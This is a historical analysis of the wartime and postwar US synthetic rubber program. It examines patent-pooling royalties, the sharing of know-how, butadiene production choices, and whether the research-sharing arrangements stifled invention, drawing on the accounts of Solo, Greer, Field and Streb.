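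Even in butadiene, the penalty did not affect every company. Standard, Shell, Phillips and Universal Oil Products had licensed one another for free, so Shell owed Standard nothing for using a Standard process covered by their agreement. But a new producer using the oil companies' processes received an eighth of a cent from the Rubber Reserve Company and owed the same amount to the companies that had licensed it. It kept no royalty income, so it had none to lose by switching to a third company's process.

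Solo's argument applies best to a company that owned a process and was considering one from outside its own group, such as one of the four oil companies considering the Houdry process, which Sun Oil backed. The companies' engineers also favored their own side most reliably in these choices. The contracts created the incentive, but Solo does not show how often it changed a decision or identify an operator that rejected a cheaper process because of the royalty. He also offers other explanations for the engineers' loyalties.

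Solo reports that Standard, Universal Oil Products, Phillips and Shell divided most of the butadiene royalties among themselves. He does not give their shares or say whether these changed when plants switched processes. If the four had fixed their shares in advance, none would have lost anything by using another's invention.

The statement also fits the war years poorly if it refers to all butadiene. In 1944, plants made about 65% of butadiene from alcohol, while the four companies' agreement covered methods of making it from petroleum. Solo may mean only the royalties on petroleum-based butadiene, or he may be describing the whole period up to 1952.

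Nobody used the elaborate procedures for mediation and arbitration. The companies may have found it easy to divide such small sums, or they may seldom have had claims to settle because each stayed with its own processes, as Solo's argument would predict.

The styrene companies did have a serious dispute over rights and fees. Standard went to court to force Dow and Monsanto to settle, although the agreement offered arbitration for such disputes. The government had limited what it would pay for styrene patents, but it had not decided which company owned what, so the companies had to resolve that themselves.

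### What the government got for its money

Despite his criticism, Solo credits the agreements with getting the plants started quickly. A new operator chosen by the Rubber Reserve Company could begin work without first tracking down every patent owner and bargaining over a license. This mattered because the program was growing quickly. In March 1942 alone, the government added eight oil companies as the target rose toward 700,000 tons a year.

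After the December 1941 agreement, patents no longer seem to have delayed GR-S. Early in 1942 Jesse Jones told Congress that the program would not reach its target of 400,000 tons until the end of 1943, about half a year late, and that he had signed contracts for less than half that amount. Time magazine's report on his testimony described the patent settlement as the one piece of good news.

The government also knew in advance roughly how much it would owe. By Solo's figures, American plants made about 1.29 million short tons of butadiene from 1943 through 1945. At an eighth of a cent a pound, the royalties would have come to about $3.2 million, or about 0.15% of Field's estimate of what the plants cost to build and run for two years. Butadiene and styrene carried the same royalty, so the two payments together added about an eighth of a cent to the cost of a pound of synthetic rubber, compared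 with about 20 cents for a pound of natural rubber.

These sums look small, but Solo doubts that anyone can tell whether the government got a good price, because neither the Rubber Reserve Company nor the patent owners ever explained how they decided what was reasonable. Elsewhere in the same study, however, he infers from the lack of complaints that the agency must have handled prices, fees and royalties well. The total was low compared with the cost of the plants, which is consistent with both judgments, but it does not show that each patent was worth an eighth of a cent or that the companies would have refused less.

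The government was much less careful about what would happen when it sold the plants. Most of the agreements promised buyers some access to patents and know-how, but often on little more than "reasonable" terms, and Solo considers the guarantees virtually nonexistent. Jones was not worried by vague contracts. He told the Rubber Survey Committee that a company would correct anything the government found unclear if asked, because "nobody is going to buck the Government". He had some reason for confidence while the government was paying for the plants and buying everything they made, but a future buyer would have no such hold over the companies that owned the patents.

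## How rubber know-how moved, and what the plants produced

Under the rubber agreements, companies shared know-how on GR-S and compounding through technical committees, and on styrene and much of butadiene through a technical adviser.

Solo criticizes most of the government's arrangements but thinks the direct exchange of know-how on the committees worked well enough among their members, Standard and the big tire companies. They were all learning to make or use the same material, and each had something to offer. Early in 1942, for instance, Standard was trying to make as much Buna S as it could at its small Baton Rouge plant so that the tire makers could run tests with it.

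The government built the first GR-S plants near tire factories, which also helped because the technicians who made the rubber could easily talk to the people who mixed and shaped it. From early 1942 it put new plants near the butadiene supply, because finished rubber was cheaper to ship than the raw materials. By then the tire companies had working plants of their own, and staff at the new plants could learn from them.

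Edward Weidlein, director of the Mellon Institute, a research institute in Pittsburgh, was the technical adviser under every agreement that called for one. He also mediated patent disputes and was the Rubber Reserve Company's only technical staff member, and he did all three jobs part-time.

Suppose a company new to butadiene found an impurity spoiling its product, and a competitor had already solved the problem. The newcomer first had to find out that the competitor's data existed, since it could not search other companies' records. It then had to justify a specific request to Weidlein, who passed the information on if he judged the transfer "necessary or desirable". The oil companies in the narrower butadiene agreement could skip these steps and deal directly with the companies they licensed.

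Solo argues that the adviser system was "utterly inadequate" once outsiders joined the program. Weidlein may well have agreed, since he testified that he had asked more than once for a proper technical staff.

### The tire makers' secrets

The best-documented attempt to get know-how out of a committee was made by another part of the government and concerned compounding. In the summer of 1942 the WPB's Rubber Branch wanted to publish a primer that would teach the whole industry to work with synthetic rubber, and on June 12 it called in compounding experts from several companies. Three weeks later the four tire companies signed their compounding agreement with the Rubber Reserve Company. The agreement required them to keep the committee's information secret. Rubber Reserve could release it to another manufacturer that needed it, but only if that manufacturer handed over everything it knew about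 the same product.

The Rubber Branch asked Rubber Reserve's president to let the companies talk, and he wrote to them that each could disclose any information it independently owned. United States Rubber still refused. The companies' staff said nobody could now separate a company's own knowledge from what it had learned in committee, and the companies had no assurance of getting anything in return.

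The branch then asked to take over the contract. Rubber Reserve's president agreed, and branch officials spent a day negotiating with the companies' patent lawyers and gave up their demand that every tire maker be included. While the lawyers were supposed to be drafting the transfer, Stanley Crossland, another Rubber Reserve official, announced that Rubber Reserve could not assign the contract after all. He had also suggested that the branch send two representatives to the committee, if they too would keep its secrets. The branch declined because it could not have put what they learned into a primer.

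In late August the tire companies offered general information but held back anything specific to tires and tubes. The branch instead offered experimental GR-S to any company willing to report its findings. The official in charge, a Dr. Rogers, said the dispute had taken a quarter of his staff's time for a month and a half. He guessed that 99% of the information at stake had nothing to do with patents.

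Rogers told this story to the Rubber Survey Committee, usually called the Baruch committee after its chairman, the financier Bernard Baruch. The other members were the chemist James Conant, president of Harvard, and the physicist Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Crossland and his lawyer had told the committee that the secrecy clause protected the companies from patent rules against disclosing secret inventions without permission. That might justify not publishing the information, but it hardly justified withholding it from the WPB. When Compton told Jesse Jones, whose agency had signed the contract, that the WPB could not see the information, Jones replied, "That doesn't sound like it is possible."

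### One recipe for GR-S

The companies cooperated more easily on making the rubber itself, partly because they agreed on a common recipe for GR-S in March 1942. The recipe fixed the proportions of the ingredients and the reaction conditions. A GR-S plant stirs butadiene and styrene into soapy water. One added chemical starts the molecules linking into chains, and another, a mercaptan, keeps the chains from growing so long that the rubber becomes too tough to work.

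Because the plants used the same recipe, engineers could compare their results. If one plant's rubber came out too stiff and another's didn't, they could look for the cause in the purity of the butadiene or the way the operators ran the reactor. A fix that worked in one plant was likely to work in the next. A tire maker could also develop its compounding on rubber from one plant and expect it to suit rubber from the others, so the government could send GR-S wherever it was needed.

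But a standard is hard to change once factories have adapted to it. By the end of the war, chemists knew of a better polymer, later famous as "cold rubber". According to Solo, tire makers objected to changing their equipment and methods again, and the program did not use the new polymer on a large scale.

Butadiene producers had no common recipe. Companies made the gas from alcohol, butane, butylene or naphtha (a light petroleum liquid), with different equipment, so much of what one operator learned would have been useless to another even if the adviser had passed it on promptly.

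### Choosing how to make butadiene

The Rubber Reserve Company let each company it hired choose its own process. Koppers chose one that started from benzol, which was very scarce, and the government canceled its butadiene assignment five months later.

The oil companies argued over their routes at a meeting on January 12, 1942. Those who favored starting from butane said that aviation fuel already needed more butylene than refineries could supply. Standard and its allies, who favored butylene, answered that the government should pay for new refinery units to produce more of it, such as Standard's own "fluid catalyst" design. The government could then shift butylene between fuel and rubber as the war required. Both arguments were reasonable, and both sides had royalties and markets at stake. Engineers backed their employers' processes, no government agency could judge between them, and Standard's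 method became the basis of the petroleum program.

The planners did not commit to butylene at once. Officials had dismissed the chemist Chaim Weizmann's process for using grain. He testified that Weidlein assured him in May that the country had all the butane it needed. Weizmann predicted that the planners would give up on butane within weeks. In mid-June, by his account, a WPB official admitted that butane had proved too difficult and that engineers were redesigning the plants to use butylene.

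Supporters of making butadiene from alcohol said the process was simpler and that Russia, Poland and Germany had used it commercially. It also needed far less steel and copper, which were scarce. George Johnson, a Nebraska power engineer who was lobbying for grain, compared companies' applications to the WPB for plants making 100,000 tons a year. The oil process required 121,763 tons of carbon steel and 5,853 tons of copper, while the Polish alcohol process required 5,120 tons of carbon steel and 1,712 tons of copper. Johnson was not neutral, and the oil plants' owners could reply that petroleum would be a cheaper raw material in peacetime. But in 1942 the country was short of steel and had over a billion bushels of surplus wheat.

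Officials had trouble taking outsiders seriously. When senators asked Jones what he would do if the alcohol producer Publicker offered him the Polish process and said it was quick, cheap and used little material, he answered, "I would not believe it." When Eugene Houdry, a well-known catalyst engineer, offered his method of making butadiene from butane, Crossland could only suggest that Phillips Petroleum look at it, and Phillips preferred its own method. The Department of Agriculture's scientists in Peoria, whose laboratory had raised penicillin yields, had a process for making butadiene from grain by way of butylene glycol. When the Secretary of Agriculture sent Baruch a report on it, Baruch replied with a sarcastic letter about agencies that kept changing their position.

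The government had one agency with plenty of technical staff, the Office of the Petroleum Coordinator, but it drew its expertise from the oil industry it was directing. Conant asked its officials whether making rubber from butylene would take material from aviation fuel. One of them put the conflict at "about 1 percent", and when Conant asked what would happen if the Army wanted much more fuel, he said that new refinery equipment would take care of it. The answer proved to be a poor forecast, and Solo describes it as "technical double-talk" from oilmen protecting their market.

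### The Soviet offer

In February 1942 the Soviet government proposed a full exchange of information on synthetic rubber. It had been making synthetic rubber on a large scale for ten years and offered to send experts, blueprints and production data. The offer reached Weidlein, who set it aside. According to the Justice Department, he said that the American program was already fixed and the information would be useless. He later told the Baruch committee that American companies were ahead in blending rubber and that an exchange might have made industry less willing to cooperate. Jones remembered only a plan for each country to send the other fifty tires, and he thought the ship carrying the tires had been sunk.

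In *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*, Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942) called this a neglect for which nobody had given them "a satisfactory explanation". An American mission went to Russia that December. By then the Allies were quarreling over when to invade Western Europe, and the Americans had settled on their own processes. The Rubber Reserve Company later reported that the trip had made no material contribution.

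It's hard to say how much the delay hurt the American program. Soviet plants made butadiene from grain alcohol, so their engineers could have helped most with the American alcohol plants, which turned out to give the least trouble. Learning in February 1942 that the alcohol route worked might have been more useful than the engineers' help, since officials didn't give that route a large share of the program until three months later.

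### What the Baruch committee recommended

The committee reported on September 10, 1942, five weeks after its appointment. It counted 578,000 long tons of natural rubber in stock on July 1 and expected 53,000 more by the start of 1944. Military and other essential needs over those eighteen months came to 842,000 tons, a figure that included nothing for car tires. Synthetic rubber plants, most of which did not exist yet, would have to supply the missing 211,000 tons.

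The committee recommended rationing civilians' gasoline to save tires. It wanted to cut the average car's driving from 6,700 miles a year to 5,000, set a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, and release enough rubber to retread the tires of people who had to drive. Rationing had to cover the whole country, including places with plenty of gasoline, and it began nationwide that December.

The committee recommended keeping the plants' existing processes. It thought that better ones would probably appear before the program had made much rubber, but that switching would take too much time, and it advised the government to "bull the present program through". Donald Nelson, the WPB's chairman, and Ferdinand Eberstadt, who ran the Army and Navy Munitions Board, had both urged this. The committee also wanted to add capacity for another 140,000 tons of GR-S a year, more capacity for two specialty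 rubbers, and a "quick" scheme to make butadiene by converting refinery equipment. It proposed a grain-based butadiene plant near the farm states, to start six months later unless the program's new head decided otherwise. He decided against the plant, and it was never built.

The committee was harsher about how officials had run the program. It found that nontechnical men had made technical decisions, relying on one part-time adviser and on committees drawn from industry, and it asked for a single administrator with a technical staff. Jones later protested that most of the industry's experts had helped him free of charge, but the committee had asked for independent experts.

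Roosevelt appointed William Jeffers, president of the Union Pacific Railroad, as Rubber Director a week later. The Rubber Reserve Company stayed in charge of building the plants and eventually of operating them. The processes were now frozen, so the new technical staff arrived too late to choose among them. Solo faults the committee for this but accepts that it lacked the time and staff to compare processes properly. With construction under way and natural rubber running out, finishing mediocre plants was probably safer than redesigning them.

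### Targets and output

The plants made far less synthetic rubber in 1943 than the committee had called for, by Solo's figures:

| 1943 | Called for (tons) | Made (tons) | Share made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-S | 450,000 | 181,470 | 40% |
| Butyl | 60,000 | 1,373 | 2% |
| All synthetics | 596,000 | 217,235 | 36% |

In the letter that opened their committee's report, Conant and colleagues hoped for 425,000 tons of GR-S and neoprene by the end of 1943, but warned that a delay of only 120 days could cut that figure by more than half. Actual output of the two rubbers was about half the hoped-for amount.

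Butadiene held the program back, and most of what there was came from alcohol:

| Butadiene (short tons) | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| From alcohol | 129,685 | 361,731 |
| From petroleum | 27,750 | 195,874 |
| Total | 157,435 | 557,605 |
| Alcohol's share | 82% | 65% |

Solo writes at one point that the alcohol plants produced all 157,435 tons for 1943, but his table shows that this was the total from every source.

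The alcohol plants gave so little trouble that operators eventually ran them at up to 213% of their rated capacity. The petroleum plants opened late, and several ran badly. Phillips's butane plant never got above 60% of its rated capacity in 1944, because it had operating problems and some of its material went into aviation gasoline. The quick refinery scheme relied on secondhand equipment, much of which broke down or needed replacing. Butyl production went even worse, and Standard did not have a satisfactory way to build and run a plant for it until June 1944.

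Some of the rejected outsiders would have done no better. A plant using Houdry's process opened in Toledo in June 1944 after repeated breakdowns, and ran at 50% of capacity late that year and 60% in 1945. Officials had refused to give Houdry's claims a proper hearing, but they were right to doubt that the process was ready.

Aviation fuel took much more from the rubber program than the oilmen had told Conant to expect. In February 1943 the Rubber Director reported that one of the butylenes was needed more urgently for high-octane gasoline than for butyl rubber. A year later he blamed other war programs for delays to the large petroleum plants. The fuel and rubber programs competed for refinery engineers, labor and equipment as well as for butylene. In July and August 1944 heavy bombing in Europe used more fuel than planners had forecast, and officials diverted butylene from rubber to gasoline.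 They could do this because the alcohol plants had butadiene to spare.

By then the country had more synthetic rubber than its factories could use. Stocks of synthetic rose from 43,806 tons to 104,495 in the first half of 1944, while stocks of natural rubber kept falling, to 93,650 long tons at the end of the year. Manufacturers still had to blend some natural rubber into almost every product. GR-S was less sticky and pliable than natural rubber, so it took more time and labor to mix, and it heated up more when it flexed, which is dangerous in a heavy truck tire. Rubber Reserve's experts had told the Baruch committee that products would need no more than 10% natural rubber, but at the end of the war the figure was about 30%.

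More open exchange among tire makers might have brought that figure down sooner, since they had kept their compounding methods to themselves. But Solo's account points at least as much to shortages of materials. Experimenters found that large truck tires could contain more GR-S if made with rayon cord and special grades of carbon black, the fine soot that strengthens rubber. Both were scarce, and rayon cord stayed scarce throughout the war despite a $75 million expansion. Nylon might have replaced it, but the technical problems of using nylon in tires were still unsolved in March 1944.

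### Miracle, triumph or near miss?

American Affairs' *The U.S. Synthetic Rubber Program* presents the program as a triumph of industrial policy. It reports that American output of synthetic rubber rose from 230 tons in 1941 to more than a million tons in 1945, and that the 51 plants producing it cost about a third as much as the Manhattan Project. It argues that the Allied war effort would have stalled by 1944 without these plants.

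The figure of a million tons looks too high. Solo records enough butadiene in 1945 for about 725,000 long tons of GR-S, and the specialty rubber programs were much smaller. A million tons is closer to the total capacity that the Baruch committee wanted. The cost comparison counts only construction. Field adds two years of operating expenses, which brings the total to about the cost of the whole Manhattan Project. Even so, the United States went from making almost no synthetic rubber in 1941 to making more than it could use three years later.

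Field objects to calling this a miracle. He argues that the program started too late and relied too heavily on the wrong raw material, and that these mistakes put the war effort at risk. A plan based on Standard's proposals was ready in November 1940, but Jones canceled it in February 1941. A month later he offered the tire companies four small GR-S plants with no money for making butadiene. American Affairs tells much the same story about Jones and concedes that "it is a wonder that the rubber program succeeded at all". The two accounts differ mainly in how they judge the program. American Affairs stresses what the plants eventually produced, while Field asks what the country needed in 1942 and 1943 and whether it could have had it sooner.

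To show the effect of the delay, Field considers an invasion of France in 1943, a year earlier than the real one. He uses the rise in American rubber consumption between 1943 and 1944, about 222,000 long tons, to estimate the extra rubber needed. Even after using up its entire stockpile of natural rubber, the country would have been some 83,000 tons short. The estimate is crude because consumption also rose for reasons besides the invasion, and Field mentions other obstacles to invading, such as the shortage of landing craft. But it suggests that a shortage of rubber alone could have ruled out an invasion that Allied planners were seriously considering.

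Field also doubts that the United States needed butadiene from petroleum to win the war. Up to the end of June 1944, the month of the Normandy landings, alcohol had supplied about three-quarters of all the butadiene made. Solo had gone further in 1959. He considered nearly all of the 415,500 tons of petroleum capacity the government had built a waste of wartime resources. The alcohol plants were producing at a rate of 412,544 tons a year in August 1944, and he calculated that another 163,000 tons of capacity would have matched the highest annual output of the war.

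This argument about the balance between alcohol and petroleum is persuasive, but it relies on hindsight. Nobody in 1942 knew that the alcohol plants would run at twice their rated capacity. Nelson told the Baruch committee that the Department of Agriculture expected the grain surplus to be gone within a year, and that a drought might leave the country short of food. Building some petroleum plants was reasonable insurance. But until May 1942 officials planned to get nearly all the butadiene from an untested process, which made much less sense.

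### How much did pooling matter?

For the first two years, cutting rubber consumption mattered more than making synthetic rubber. By Field's figures, Americans used about 293,000 long tons less in 1943 than in 1941, a drop larger than the entire synthetic output of 1943. Gasoline rationing explains only part of the drop, since the government had also restricted new tires, and consumption had been even lower in 1942. The country was also drawing down its stockpile of natural rubber, which had fallen to 140,000 tons by the end of 1943.

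The government financed the plants that produced about 95% of peak wartime output and leased them to their operators for a dollar a year, according to American Affairs. An agreement to share patents would not have persuaded any company to build a butadiene plant at its own expense, because the gas had no peacetime market.

The timing of the output also depended more on construction than on cooperation. In the spring of 1941, Frank Howard of Standard estimated that reaching large-scale production would take 24 to 30 months. The government did not commit to a large program until January 1942, and production became large in 1944, about when Howard's estimate implied it would.

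Pooling mattered most for GR-S, where a newcomer could take on a plant without first negotiating for patents and could start from the common recipe. But the butadiene supply limited how much GR-S the plants could make. In 1943, the program's most dangerous year, most of that butadiene came from alcohol, so the program relied largely on Union Carbide's own work. Nelson testified that Union Carbide was the only company that had done the engineering for an alcohol process when the government was choosing.

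## What the rubber pool did to new research, and how it ended

When the war ended, GR-S still could not replace natural rubber in heavy truck and aircraft tires, and nobody knew whether it would still be used in car tires once natural rubber was available again. The operators' contracts gave them little reason to improve GR-S, so the government paid for the research.

According to Solo, it had two aims. The first was to develop a rubber that would not overheat in heavy tires, so that the country could stop depending on shipments from Southeast Asia. The second was to make synthetic rubber good and cheap enough to compete with natural rubber, because otherwise nobody would buy the plants.

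### Where the research money went

By the middle of 1952 the government had spent almost $41 million:

| Recipients | Research spending to June 30, 1952 |
|---|---|
| Companies | $24,378,791 |
| Universities | $12,882,311 |
| Others, mainly research institutes and the National Bureau of Standards | $3,634,737 |
| Total | $40,895,839 |

The university figure overstates how much went to academic research. The University of Akron received $7.6 million of it to run a government laboratory that evaluated new rubbers, which left about $5.3 million for all other work at 19 universities, including Akron. Among the companies, Copolymer Corporation, which ran a GR-S plant at Baton Rouge, received about $7.3 million. United States Rubber received $4.5 million, Goodyear and Firestone about $3 million each, Goodrich $2.5 million, and Standard's research company $1,008.

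The government employed very few rubber scientists of its own. Committees from the companies, universities and institutes it funded decided what to study, and the government circulated the results to the companies operating its plants. Paul Greer, a chemical engineer who ran the program's research from 1950 to 1955, described the work in an oral history with the historian Peter Morris, *Paul S. Greer* (1985). The Akron laboratory could try a recipe in a test tube and then make several hundred gallons of it. If the rubber looked promising, a tire factory made tires from it and the program tested them on the road. Greer put research at about 2% of the program's funding, which he thought was normal for a chemical company.

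Three inventions dominate the argument over whether this arrangement worked.

### Cold rubber

The wartime plants made GR-S at about 50°C. At lower temperatures the molecular chains form more regularly, and the rubber contains less gel, a tangled material that mixes poorly and makes worse tires. But cooling also slows the reaction, which has to finish in a reasonable time. Chemists could speed it up with stronger catalysts, but most of the recipes they tried with them gave poor rubber.

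Goodrich's research chiefs told Solo that before the war the company had held nine patents covering a complete cold process, and had put all nine into the pool. They had suggested making GR-S cold from the start, but refrigeration machinery was too scarce. In the winter of 1943–44, Greer worked at a plant in California where engineers lowered the temperature as far as the equipment allowed. The rubber was slightly better, but not enough to justify the lost output.

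None of this explains why Goodrich left the process alone after 1945. When Solo asked, the research staff said they had not been interested in cold rubber, or in GR-S generally. Goodrich's government contract barred it from exploiting a GR-S discovery for its own advantage or saving one for later. The staff did the projects the committees assigned and sent in the data.

In the laboratory, German chemists had meanwhile solved the problem of speed. *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change* (Streb, 2003), a comparison of the German and American programs, reports that I.G. Farben could make the rubber in 12 hours at 10°C by combining an oxidizing agent with a reducing agent. American plants took as long at 50°C. American investigators brought the method home in 1945, but according to Solo, their reports were almost forgotten until Phillips Petroleum picked them up. Phillips made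 butadiene for the government but did not run a GR-S plant, and it hoped to enter the rubber business with better know-how than companies that had been making GR-S for years. It turned the German theory into a working process, built a pilot plant and had tires tested. Solo says the government took up the work only in 1949.

Greer, unlike Solo, called cold rubber the research program's "primary achievement" and treated Phillips as a participant. He said Phillips was making experimental cold rubber for the government's tire tests under a research agreement by October 1947, while Solo says Phillips had no research contract while it developed the process. Greer had a stake in the program's reputation, but the speed of the changeover supports his dates. By the end of 1949, half the GR-S capacity then in operation was making cold rubber. That would have been very quick if the government had first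 taken an interest that year, even though the plants mainly needed cooling equipment for their reactors.

Either way, the process succeeded. Together with better carbon blacks, it produced treads that lasted an estimated 10 to 30% longer than natural rubber ones.

### Oil-extended rubber

GR-S plants added mercaptan to keep the rubber workable by limiting the length of its chains. A young Goodrich chemist named Pfau thought this sacrificed the strength that longer chains would give. He proposed letting the chains grow longer and softening the rubber with oil. Oil was also much cheaper than butadiene and styrene, so each pound of rubber would cost less. Solo puts the eventual saving in raw materials at perhaps 20% or more.

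Pfau's experiments went well, but Goodrich's managers did not want the trouble, and they could point to real risks, such as the oil seeping through the tire and rotting its fabric. Pfau took the idea to General Tire, which hired him. General ran a GR-S plant for the government, but its operating contract would have required it to disclose the results if it had developed the process there. General went instead to Polymer Corporation, the Canadian government's rubber company in Sarnia, Ontario, and in 1951 the two companies produced oil-extended GR-S.

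Greer traced the invention to his own program. In the tire test of October 1947, Phillips's rubber was so tough that the tire factory mixed in about 20% oil instead of the usual 5%. The tires performed well, but natural rubber was becoming plentiful again, and nobody followed up on it. Greer suspected that General had noticed the result.

The Korean War broke out in 1950 and the price of natural rubber soared. That October, General's representatives told Greer's office that they could make 22% more rubber without using any more scarce materials. They would not explain how until the government agreed to pay, but officials insisted on knowing what they were buying first. Early the next year, Greer said, Goodyear brought the government a method that seemed to do the same thing. The government tried it in a plant and put it into production. Solo gives a less flattering account, in which officials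 worked out what General must have done and commissioned another tire maker to develop a rival process.

General had applied for a patent in November 1950 but did not get it until December 1960, after a court ordered the Patent Office to grant it. It then sued Firestone. In *General Tire & Rubber Co. v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co* (1972), the trial judge, Battisti, upheld the patent and called the case "perhaps the most protracted in existence anywhere in the world." According to Greer, the appeals court agreed in 1973 that the patent was valid but found that it fell under General's research agreement with the government, so the government could license it to General's rivals. The Supreme Court let that decision stand in 1974.

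The ruling matters for Solo's argument because he counted General among the companies that made their discoveries outside the research program. Steelman's 1950 report, which Solo reprints, makes this doubtful. Steelman wrote that since March 1949 every company operating a GR-S plant had worked under a research agreement covering all its research on general-purpose rubber, whoever paid for it. General operated one of those plants. Greer, however, recalled that General's agreement was narrower than the others. Solo allowed for a mistake, writing that the outsiders were free to profit from their discoveries "or thought themselves to be". His argument is about motives, so what General believed in 1950 matters more than what a court decided 23 years later.

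### Synthetic "natural" rubber

Natural rubber is a chain of isoprene molecules in a regular arrangement that chemists could not reproduce. I.G. Farben's scientists had told American investigators that only a synthetic with the same structure would work in airplane and truck tires. The government paid for years of research on synthetic rubber for these heavy tires. In 1955 it was still granting $150,000 a year for this work to one company, founded by Oliver Burke, a former head of the government's research office.

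Solo reports that Goodrich, Firestone and Goodyear each announced that they had synthesized a near-copy of natural rubber "just 6 months after the sale" of the government's plants. Nobody had assigned them the work, and the news surprised the officials in charge. Solo saw this as the clearest proof that the program had failed, because the companies could solve the problem but did so only when they could own the solution.

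His dates need correcting, because he relied on technical papers and an article from October and November 1955. Greer, who wrote to Goodrich at the time about its discovery, said that Goodrich had announced it in December 1954 and Firestone early in the spring of 1955. So at least two of the three companies made their announcements before the government completed the plant sales late that spring, while their research agreements with the government were still in force.

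Congress had ordered the sale of the plants in 1953, and by December 1954, when Goodrich announced its discovery, the companies had been negotiating over them for about seven months. Goodrich could have held its news until the outcome was fairly clear, but its account of the discovery does not suggest that it withheld a result. It had been trying out a new type of catalyst, developed by the German chemist Karl Ziegler, hoping to make a better plastic from isoprene. When its chemists examined the product with infrared light, they saw the pattern of natural rubber. Firestone used a different catalyst, lithium metal.

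Goodrich told the government that it had paid for the work itself and that the work fell outside its research agreement. Greer disagreed, because the agreement covered polymers made from the chemical family that includes butadiene and isoprene. The Justice Department later sued Goodrich so that everyone who had bought a government plant could use the process for free. Firestone said it did not know whether the agreement applied and would publish its process without arguing the point.

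### Did sharing remove the reward for invention?

Solo thought so. The government's own reports named only cold rubber and oil-extended rubber as major advances, and in his view both came from companies outside the research program. He also credited outside companies with several smaller inventions. Phillips developed a harder-wearing carbon black, and General found a way to mix carbon black into rubber while it was still liquid. Dow and Polymer developed a catalyst that they said would raise the yield of butadiene from petroleum by 20%. Phillips and General later joined the program, collected their subsidies and, as far as Solo could find, invented nothing else of importance. He concluded that a company with no hope of profit or fear of competition will make only a token effort.

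There is better evidence that companies stopped looking for improvements they would have to give away than that they made discoveries and hid them until the sale. Goodrich's staff made almost exactly the first claim about GR-S, and the company let Pfau leave with a valuable idea. For the second, Solo relies mainly on the timing of the natural-rubber announcements, but a new catalyst that had just made the synthesis possible would also explain that timing.

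The comparison between insiders and outsiders is weaker than it looks. Solo counts four companies outside the program: Phillips, General, Dow and Polymer. They produced a striking amount for so few companies, but they collaborated with one another, so they were not four independent trials, and the status of two is disputed. Solo also presumes that they stayed out because they expected to earn more from their research than other companies did. Such companies would probably have worked harder on rubber under any rules.

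The outsiders also built on earlier work. Phillips used published German research. General hired its inventor from Goodrich, and I.G. Farben had worked on adding oil to Buna S during the war. Greer also pointed out that oil extension depends on cold rubber, because chains grown long at the old, higher temperature form too much gel. The outsiders' contribution was to take ideas that others had ignored and get them ready for a factory. This is consistent with Solo's complaint that the people running the program had the essential data "under their noses" and did nothing with it.

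The delays had other causes. During the war the country lacked refrigeration equipment and could not spare the output. In 1948 manufacturers could buy all the natural rubber they wanted, so they had little use for a way to extend the supply of synthetic rubber. Their interest revived with the Korean War.

Solo treats his most useful case as minor. Inner tubes made of butyl cracked in very cold weather, a serious problem in Canada. Polymer made butyl under a license from Standard, and the two companies had agreed to exchange patents and technical information. Polymer asked Standard for help, got no ready answer and solved the problem itself by adding oil, which also made the rubber cheaper. Standard later claimed to have solved it too. Polymer belonged to a government and had to share what it learned, the two conditions that supposedly prevent invention. But it sold its own rubber in an open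 market and would lose customers if the tubes cracked. Standard ran its American butyl plants for a fixed fee and collected a fixed royalty, so a better butyl would have earned it nothing extra. This suggests the fee contracts did at least as much harm as the sharing.

Solo also blamed how the government managed the research. No one person was responsible for results, and a scientist with a good idea had to sell it to "committees layered upon committees". He proposed that the government offer large prizes, or contracts that paid well if a project worked and little or nothing if it failed. He noted that a Russian chemist had developed a cheap way to make butadiene to win a prize from the Czar's government. With a prize, the inventor gets a reward and everyone can still use the invention.

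In *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* (1989), the fullest history of the research, Morris judges the effort ultimately a failure and concludes that vigorous competition is the best way to stimulate innovation. He finds such government programs far better at improving existing products than at creating new ones. This finding fits two of the three inventions reasonably well, since cold and oil-extended rubber were both improved forms of GR-S and the program brought both into its plants.

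Greer rejected the charge of failure. He told Morris that without cold rubber and oil extension the plants would have sold for little more than scrap. He also thought the companies would have taken longer to exploit Ziegler's catalysts if the program had not built up their research staffs. He agreed with the scientists who said its wartime work had laid the foundations of modern polymer science, and he would have run another such program "just about the same way." A count of inventions misses these benefits, and Solo gives them little weight.

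### Fixed prices in Germany

The German program is another way to test what the American contracts did. I.G. Farben made the same rubber, also for a government at war, but under different terms. Its 1937 agreement for the plant at Schkopau guaranteed a price that covered its costs and let it keep 10% of any savings it made in-house. Later it sold at prices set by a state commissioner, who cut them from 4 marks a kilogram in 1937 to 2.30 marks after 1940. I.G. had to expect further cuts, so it had good reason to keep lowering its costs.

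Streb compared the cost of making a unit of rubber at Schkopau, taken from company archives, with the average cost at the 15 American plants. American costs fell faster. But the American plants began with butadiene made mostly from grain alcohol, which cost about four times as much as butadiene made from oil, and by 1948 they used only the cheaper kind. To remove this effect, Streb recalculated American costs as if all the butadiene had come from oil from the beginning. In this table the cost in the first year of large-scale production, 1939 in Germany and 1943 in the United States, equals 100:

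| Year of production | Schkopau | American plants | American plants, if all butadiene had come from oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 76 | 86 | 103 |
| Third | 74 | 65 | 101 |
| Sixth | 64 | 38 | 96 |
| Seventh | no figure | 39 | 97 |

By this calculation, the German plant cut its costs by 36% in five years, while the Americans achieved almost no savings beyond those from changing raw material. Streb concludes that cost-plus contracts led American companies to pursue output, while fixed prices led I.G. to pursue efficiency.

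The conclusion is plausible, but the gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. Two-thirds of the reduction in Germany came in the second year, when German output of Buna S rose by 80%, and a new plant's cost per ton usually falls as it nears capacity. German prices were frozen throughout, while American consumer prices rose by more than a third between 1943 and 1948. Streb does not adjust for this inflation, which made a constant cost in cents a real saving. He also acknowledges that nobody has established how much the use of concentration camp prisoners and other slave workers reduced German firms' costs.

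Streb also argues that the exchange agreements led American companies to hold back advanced research until they regained exclusive patent rights in 1955. He points out that I.G., whose patents were protected, was ahead in cold rubber and oil extension by the end of the war. American companies quickly turned I.G.'s leads into products, so they did not lack the skill. But I.G. had a long head start, having resumed its synthetic rubber research in 1926. Streb relies on Solo for what American companies did with their research money, so he adds no independent evidence on that point. And cold rubber and oil-extended rubber were both in production years before 1955.

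### How the exchange ended

The companies wanted the exchange agreements to end. Solo presumes that they wanted to build up their own patents and know-how before the government sold the plants. The Rubber Reserve Company resisted because it depended on the operators for nearly all its technical progress, but the agreements ended in stages between 1946 and 1952.

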